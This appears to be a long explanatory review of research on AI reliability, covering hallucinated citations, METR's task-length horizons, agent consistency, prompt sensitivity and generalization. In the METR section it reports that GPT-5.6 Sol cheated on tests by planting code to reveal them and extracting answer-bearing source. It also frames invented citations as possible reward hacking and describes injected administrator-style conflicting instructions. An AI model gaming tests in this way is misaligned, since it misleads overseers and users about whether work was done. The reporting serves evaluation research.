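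Nguyen and colleagues then trained a kind of dimmer switch for each part of each network to find which parts affected the choice to answer or abstain. Typically, about 5% of them mattered. Those in earlier layers pushed towards answering, while others in later layers pushed towards abstaining but were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read the same parts made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did, so the models were not using all the information they had. The models had between 3 and 14 billion weights, with a follow-up on models of up to 35 billion, and most of the questions could not be answered from the material given. The findings may not apply to frontier models or to half-remembered facts.

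*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests language models with invented terms. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Octave of Florian", and kept only those that did not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When asked whether such a term existed, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated it as real about 6% of the time. When asked what the term meant, it gave an explanation about 42% of the time, which was worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about 33%.

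The difference comes from the phrasing, since "What does it mean?" assumes that the term exists. The gap fits the idea that models often have some signal that they lack knowledge but don't use it. The 42% figure probably overstates the harm, because some of the invented terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis", combine real words in a way that makes a meaning easy to guess, and an explanation still counts as a hallucination unless the model signals that it is guessing. Even when models abstained, they sometimes made other false claims, which Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 such responses they checked. In many cases, web search helped models identify terms that did not exist.

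### False sources in real use

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed, and then defended, a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. People who write about AI have since made the same mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and that a reporter covering AI lost a job in 2026 for publishing quotations an AI had made up. These cases show that professionals still miss false sources, but we can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody counts the briefs and articles whose AI-supplied sources were real.

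In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine to open models, comparing base models with versions that had gone through later training. A third of the questions had no correct source to cite, so any citation would be false. Overall, invented citations rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations made the trained models invent far more and the three original base models invent fewer, a difference in effect of about 48 percentage points. Asking only for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

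This looks like what Kalai and colleagues would predict if training rewards answers that only appear to have support. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before running the tests, that later training would increase invention most where the pressure to invent was greatest, and it didn't. The models may instead have supplied citations because they had learned to follow instructions and were asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the cause. The models were also much smaller than the frontier models of 2026, so the 56.7% figure doesn't show how often frontier models invent court cases.

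## Do agents still fail on long tasks?

Agents still fail on long tasks, but they can now complete much longer ones than before. In 2023, GPT-4 failed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By February 2026, the best public model failed that often only on tasks that take a skilled person about twelve hours. It is less clear how much more reliable agents have become on tasks they usually complete, which matters to anyone who wants to leave them unsupervised.

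### Do errors multiply?

Yann LeCun argued in talks in 2023 that language models could not stay accurate over long answers, because each word a model writes has some chance of introducing an error it can't recover from. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The same arithmetic applies to agents, whose steps are actions such as editing a file or running a program.

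An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that chance rises to 90%, and it falls to 37% only at 1,000 steps. Any fixed error rate therefore makes an error almost certain in a long enough task. But cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long with the same reliability, and nothing in this calculation limits how many times developers can do that.

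The formula also assumes that an agent can't undo its mistakes. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, so its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Programming suits this kind of repair because a broken program often produces an error message. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes agents' improvement on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

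In some work, later steps depend little on earlier ones. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared software and science to adding things to a house, where a badly hung door does not bring down the roof, although a bad foundation might. To find out how far errors multiply in practice, researchers have to measure how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

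### How METR measures task length

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. An agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

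chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a smaller fraction if the curve is flatter. Both horizons are measured in the time people take, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed.

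Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks, gives the same doubling time for the whole period, but a shorter one of about 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table combines figures from *Time Horizon 1.1* with METR's later result for Claude Opus 4.6. The range for that result comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

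| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

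The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon in the table. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same multiple on this scale can represent different increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold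 gains.

### Are the failures random?

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its success rate would fall with task length as LeCun's formula predicts. The tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completed 50% of the time, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. An agent that completed half of 12-hour tasks would therefore complete 80% of tasks that take almost four hours.

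The measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons are wider. METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, using its older set of tasks. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes the 50% horizon between five and six times as long. In a March note, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, a gap of roughly ten times.

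You would expect a wide gap if failures cluster in particular tasks. In an extreme case, an agent might always solve half the tasks of every length and never the other half. Its success rate would be 50% at every length, so it would have no 80% horizon.

GPT-5's success depends partly on which task it is given. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a separate coin toss, six runs would all have the same result for only about 3% of tasks.

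However, part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from errors in the human timings and occasional failures on easy tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When a recorded time is much too short, an agent's failure on a hard task counts as a failure on an easy one. Agents also sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so a few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon was then about four times the 80% horizon, not far above the factor of three that a constant failure rate would produce.

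The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence for clustering. The all-or-nothing results are better evidence because they don't depend on the curve. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong", and their preferred model lets repeated runs on the same task succeed or fail together.

An agent that fails the same task every time probably lacks a skill or misreads the instructions, and LeCun's account of accumulating errors does not describe this well. Retrying also helps less when the same tasks keep failing. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 88% of the time, but if a third of the tasks always fail, retrying can't raise the share solved above about 67%. A user also can't count on a second agent to catch what the first one missed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie,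 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates understates the chance that they all fail.

Researchers still disagree about how much the variation between tasks lowers the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a leading model could succeed 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty that takes a person about 110 minutes, but that for a task picked at random, the figure drops to about five minutes. A METR researcher replied that METR's own figure for what appeared to be the same model was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The 80% figures are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

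### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR is running out of tasks that the agents it tests cannot do. *Time Horizon 1.1* includes only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR measured human times for just five of the 31, so a few results can greatly change a leading model's horizon. When METR excluded the tasks it had published, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because of a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

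OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol strained the measure further. METR found that it cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some tasks it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the 50% horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is its usual practice, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours.
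- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest figure is the most useful to someone who wants the work done as asked, since a program that only passes the tests may be worthless. But it may understate what the model could do if it had no chance to cheat, because a run with cheating doesn't show whether an honest attempt would have worked.

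Agents that can handle longer tasks might still fail at very long projects, because these may not be single tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can't usefully split the job of finding one bug, but a team can easily split a month of software work. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project and assign the pieces to others. Agents had already built a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take one person weeks or months. Cotra still expects this approach to fall short in general, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who don't see the whole might itself take two months.

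### Is a 50% success rate good enough?

In May 2026, as the Mythos result spread on social media, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "50% is a low bar". He wrote that reliability was the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph of what models can do half the time does not address it. He expected that METR's supposedly exhausted tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if the required success rate were 80%, and more if it were 95%.

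The individual results for Opus 4.6 support him. Cotra reports that, of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Its work on the other ten is useful to a programmer who checks it, but not to a company that sends it straight to customers.

METR agrees that a 50% horizon is not enough to decide which jobs to hand over to an agent. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) wrote that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of 10 to 20 seconds, which mainly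 shows that the curve is unreliable at that success rate.

METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow. If that is right, reliability will keep improving, but with a delay. Given a tenfold gap between the two horizons and a doubling time of 89 to 131 days, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 10 to 15 months.

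The evidence that the 50% and 80% horizons grow in parallel is weaker than it looks, because METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve rather than measuring them independently. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the published 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon grew only about two and a half times. This doesn't show that reliability is falling behind, because METR changed its set of tasks in between, and stray failures on easy tasks may account for much of the difference.

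People don't succeed every time either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with the success rate of METR's human testers at each task length. Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This probably makes the models look better than they are, because METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

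Marcus had earlier objected to the time scale itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he and Davis argued that how long a task takes people depends on too many things to represent its difficulty. For example, someone could assemble one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each right.

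Nguyen and Fithian's results partly answer this objection. Across METR's software tasks, how long a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI well overall, but fails to in roughly the range Marcus and Davis chose for their example. The objection is stronger across different kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

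### Does the same agent succeed twice?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of 15 models released over two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they kept only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

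They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. From this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness covers how well the agent copes with faulty tools, changed formats and reworded instructions.
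- Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often it breaks rules, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, and how much harm that does.

Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate improvement in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

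Some of this follows from how the score works. For each task, consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, it becomes more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. The overall score also leaves out safety, where recent models did much better. Rabanser and colleagues excluded it because an average can hide a rare disaster. And most models already handled faulty tools and changed formats so well that they had little room to improve.

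Recent models are better calibrated, which means that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. To help with that, the agent has to report higher confidence on successes than on failures. If failures cluster in particular tasks, an agent that could identify those tasks would be much safer to use. This ability generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

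The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so it covers a narrow range of work, none of it like METR's day-long projects. It supports Marcus's point that a higher success rate does not by itself make an agent dependable, but it cannot show how reliability changes as tasks grow longer.

### The models of late 2026

METR published new measurements in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

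The models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Errors that compound from step to step don't explain these results well, because an agent can complete every step of designing a test and still produce one that isn't useful.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. The length of the tasks may be only part of the reason they fell short. Employees know their organisation's habits and past decisions, whereas METR compares its agents with people who are new to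 the task. METR describes a two-hour horizon as the work a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is often less than an experienced colleague would get done.

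## Does rewording a problem still change the answer?

Strong models now usually give the same answer to a school arithmetic problem however it is worded. They are less consistent on logic puzzles, where rewriting the clues or presenting them as a story still changes how many puzzles the models solve. Most of the evidence comes from models much less capable than the best current ones.

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answers to change when the wording, order or layout of a question changes but the right answer does not. Marcus and Davis found it in 2020, when GPT-3 treated the same drink as deadly or safe depending on how they framed the story. This sensitivity matters because it may reveal how a model gets its answers. A child who understands addition can solve a word problem about kiwis just as easily when the name and numbers change. If a model can't, it may have matched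 the question to remembered text instead of working it out.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New name and numbers | Sofia picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 46 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does she have? | 31 + 46 + 62 = 139 |
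| Irrelevant clause | The plain problem, with the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. | Still 190 |

When o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, met the version with the small kiwis, it subtracted them and answered 185.

### The Apple study

The kiwi problem comes from the best-known study of this weakness, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each one into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, plus rules to keep the answers sensible, such as whole numbers of kiwis. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems, which they gave to 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion weights to OpenAI's o1-preview.

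| Percentage right | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 18 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87 | 79 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 77 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names, but neither change had much effect on the strongest models. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's score, and Phi-3-mini's fell by more than 65 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues then tested some models again after showing them eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. Several did no better, though a few of the weaker ones improved a lot.

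GSM-Symbolic also tested problems with added clauses that changed the answer. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A further price cut after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 then reduces it to $18. With two such additions, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 81% to 38% and GPT-4o's from 95% to 88%, while o1-preview's hardly changed. These problems take more steps, so a lower score on them does not show sensitivity to wording.

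Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically. They compared the models with what they would expect of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, not with schoolchildren's measured scores.

### Larger numbers and too few problems

The 50 versions of a problem share the same underlying sum, so a model that can't do the sum will miss most of them. The 5,000 answers therefore carry much less information than 5,000 unrelated ones would. The original analysis also treated each model's score on the first 100 problems as exact, although luck affects that score too. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their results would not be statistically significant under one group of critics' assumptions.

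Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the open models, using a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. The effect was statistically significant in only eight. At the usual 5% threshold, about one model in 20 would show a significant effect by chance, so the effect was probably real in some of the eight. The other twelve may also be affected, because a drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original problems.

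Part of the effect came from the size of the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the numbers in their original range but had to widen it a little to find enough values that gave sensible answers, so the new problems had larger numbers. Models tend to make more mistakes with larger numbers, partly because any particular large number is rarer in the training text. Number size is a confound because it changed along with the wording and could lower the scores by itself.

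To separate the two, Długosz and colleagues gave each problem a score for its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

The sum covers every whole number n written in digits. The plain kiwi problem scores log₁₀ 44 + log₁₀ 58, or about 3.4, and making either number ten times larger adds 1. With γ included in the analysis, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

They also looked for what was going wrong in the eight, by rewriting the worked examples that came before each problem. The models turned out to have different weaknesses:

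- Gemma-2B still did worse on the new problems after a simple rewording, but not when the examples listed every quantity first. It may have been losing track of which number belonged to which thing.
- Phi-2 did worse until the examples had it write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer, which points to weak arithmetic.
- Llama-3-8B often gave no answer at all in the new text formats, perhaps because it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem at the same time.
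- Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did worse only with the standard examples, and large numbers affected them little. Długosz and colleagues could explain these two only by patterns learned from training data.

These explanations are guesses based on the models' behavior, since nobody examined the networks' inner workings. Still, only two of the 20 models clearly fit the account that Mirzadeh and colleagues gave of all 25.

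### Were the extra clauses really irrelevant?

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops than the new numbers did, but Długosz and colleagues did not retest them. A LessWrong post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), tested this kind of clause on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. With these, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024.

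GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. In one clause that failed, officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, which could easily change the player's total. One that passed described a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, which did not apply to the number in the question. On the 117 problems, the models' scores fell by at most two points, too little to distinguish from chance. Opus 4.6, as a second judge, passed 36% of the clauses, and the drops were again too small to distinguish from chance.

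The GPT-4o version tested was the one current when the Apple study came out, so better models can't explain why the drop disappeared. Much of the original drop may have come from clauses that a sensible reader would take into account. But some of the mistakes were plain errors. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

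Keeping only one clause in eight may also have removed some that were fair but tricky. The 117 problems are enough to rule out a 30-point drop, but not a drop of a few points.

### Seven kinds of change

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) later compared older and newer models on the same altered problems. Golsefid made seven kinds of change to the 100 original problems, each at five levels. For most kinds, a higher level meant a stronger change. Language models wrote the altered versions and helped check them, and 4,473 versions passed the checks.

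The table gives each model's stability, which is the percentage of problems it got right, weighted by how much of each problem's text was changed. If a model gets a problem with 10% of its text changed right and one with 40% changed wrong, its stability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, although it got half the problems right. The first row gives ordinary accuracy.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
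|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| No valid answer | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

Rewording lowered every model's score by less than four points. Irrelevant sentences and padding each lowered the score of GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, by more than 20 points, but barely affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Formatting was once a serious problem too. Golsefid cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points on one task.

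The low scores in the last two rows have other causes. For conflicting instructions, Golsefid left the problem unchanged and added text telling the model to do something else, sometimes written as a command from an administrator. A model that obeys the added text has understood it but followed the wrong instruction.

The problems in the last row have no answer, and the correct response is to point that out. The models usually did so when information was missing, but when a problem rested on an impossible premise, Phi-4-mini did so 47% of the time and the other three only 7% to 8%. The instructions called for a number, which may have encouraged the models to give one.

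### Logic puzzles

School problems need only a few steps, and researchers can make logic puzzles much longer. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used puzzles in which every clue offers two possibilities and at least one must be true. Here is a small example, in which everyone is on either the red team or the blue team:

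1. Ana is blue or Ben is blue.
2. Ana is blue or Ben is red.
3. Ana is red or Cai is blue.
4. Ana is red or Cai is red.

If Ana is red, the first two clues put Ben on both teams. If Ana is blue, the last two put Cai on both teams, so no arrangement works. A simple program can settle such puzzles quickly, even with hundreds of clues. It treats each clue as "if not this, then that" and checks whether there is anyone for whom being red implies being blue and being blue implies being red. The order of the clues can't affect the result.

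Rewording puzzles affected the four open reasoning models that Es-sebbani and colleagues tested, which had 14 to 120 billion weights. Shuffling the clues changed their accuracy on every type of puzzle, though it helped on one type, probably by breaking up misleading runs of related clues. Switching between fixed wordings, such as ones about teams, door locks or letters, made little difference. But when a language model retold the clues as detective, spy or heist stories, accuracy fell by about 25 points. The stories kept the logic almost intact but buried it in more text, so the models may have had more trouble finding the clues than combining them.

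*RiddleBench* (2025) found a smaller effect in QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Shuffling the clues lowered its accuracy from 42% to 36% on puzzles about family relationships and from 18% to 14% on puzzles about seating plans. Training can reduce such effects. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues, who used reordered problems to improve models' reasoning.

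OpenAI's models lose more accuracy when a problem's clues are rewritten than when they are shuffled. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them on puzzles about who is in front of whom. Shuffling the clues changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the clues, for instance by turning "Ana is in front of Ben" into "Ben is behind Ana", lowered accuracy by another 9 points for GPT-4.1 and another 11 for GPT-5.

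### Changes that an average hides

Accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change. When the same study added distracting clues, GPT-5-mini went from right to wrong on 14.8% of puzzles and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its accuracy barely changed. Chance could explain much of this, because a model with an 82% chance of solving each puzzle would show almost the same pattern if it answered every unchanged puzzle twice.

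Rewording a question can turn a wrong answer right as well as a right answer wrong, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has memorized a test. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which models failed the original question but passed a paraphrase, the opposite of what memorizing the original would produce.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested more directly for remembered answers. They made small changes to the logic of published problems, such as replacing "or" with "and", and used a solver to work out the new answers. On the FOLIO problem set, Gemma3-27B did about as well as before when the right answer stayed the same, but 23 points worse when it changed. It gave the old answer to 28% of the problems whose answer had changed. Memory would explain this, but FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain),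 so a model that gets an altered problem wrong will often give the old answer anyway.

None of these results come from the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and GPT-5 from August 2025, and most of the other models are older or much smaller. Since o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash already handled reworded and padded school problems well, today's leading models very probably do too. It is less certain that they handle rewritten logic puzzles well, because GPT-5 lost slightly more accuracy on those than the older GPT-4.1 did.

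## Do models still fail on problems unlike their training data?

Language models can now solve some problems whose answers are not in their training data, including a famous open problem in mathematics. Yet when they can't run code, they still fail at simple puzzles that take hundreds of steps. Much of the evidence suggests that the length of the puzzles causes these failures, though critics see them as proof that models break down on unfamiliar problems.

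### Interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose someone measures squares with sides of 1, 2 and 3 metres, finds areas of 1, 4 and 9 square metres, and fits a straight line to the results. The best line is area = 4 × side − 3.33. For a side of 2.5 metres, the line gives 6.7 square metres, close to the true 6.25. Estimating between known cases like this is called interpolation. For a side of 10 metres, the line gives 37 square metres, far below the true 100. Estimating beyond the known cases is called extrapolation.

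A curve with a squared term would pass through all three points and get the 10-metre square exactly right. So extrapolation can work if the fitted function has the same form as the real rule. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks tend to learn functions that match the rule only where they have examples, as his network trained on even numbers did. Researchers call successful extrapolation beyond the training data "out-of-distribution generalization".

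A side of 10 metres is clearly outside the range of 1 to 3, but it is much harder to say what is outside the range of a model trained on most public text. Most sentences occur only once even in a large collection of text, as Lake and Baroni (2017) noted in *Generalization without Systematicity*, so if only exact matches count as familiar, nearly everything a user types is new. Developers also rarely publish their training data. Even if they did, nobody has a good way to measure how far a problem is from that data, as Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) point out in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. Most problems can also be split into familiar pieces in many ways. For example, a question about the floor area of an L-shaped hallway may be new, but it can be answered by adding the areas of two rectangles.

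The claim that models fail on problems unlike their training data is hard to refute because "unlike" is vague. When a model solves an unusual problem, a critic can say that the training data must have contained something similar, and when it fails, the critic can say that the data didn't. Some researchers avoid this by training the models themselves, so they know exactly which problems are new to the model. Others change the rules of a familiar task or generate problems at random. Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles has its own rule to work out.

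### New combinations of known parts

Lake and Baroni created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. A person who knows what "walk twice" means and learns the word "jump" can immediately follow "jump twice". Lake and Baroni trained small networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

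| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only on its own | 90.3% |
| Action sequences longer than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only on its own | 1.2% |

The networks did better with "turn left" because many other training examples, such as "walk left", also included the action of turning left. When Lake and Baroni added 32 different combinations containing "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 88%. The networks could generalize, but they needed many more examples than a person would.

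Later work found ways around the failure. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave 14 worked examples of commands and their actions to a version of GPT-3, which then got 16% of the longer sequences right. When they also showed it how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve those in order, it got 99.7% right. People supplied the splitting method, and the examples covered every kind of command, but GPT-3 applied the method to thousands of commands that were not in the prompt. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) then showed that a network can combine known parts about as systematically as people do if it is trained on a stream of tasks that require it.

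Ordinary training still doesn't reliably teach models to handle sequences longer than those they trained on. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) trained two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on SCAN's shorter sequences and tested them on the longer ones. The models scored 12% and 18%. Rewarding them for fully correct answers raised the scores to 18% and 23%, close to the best 2017 network's 21%. Reasoning models often split problems into parts without being told to, so frontier models would probably do far better.

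### Changed rules and rare cases

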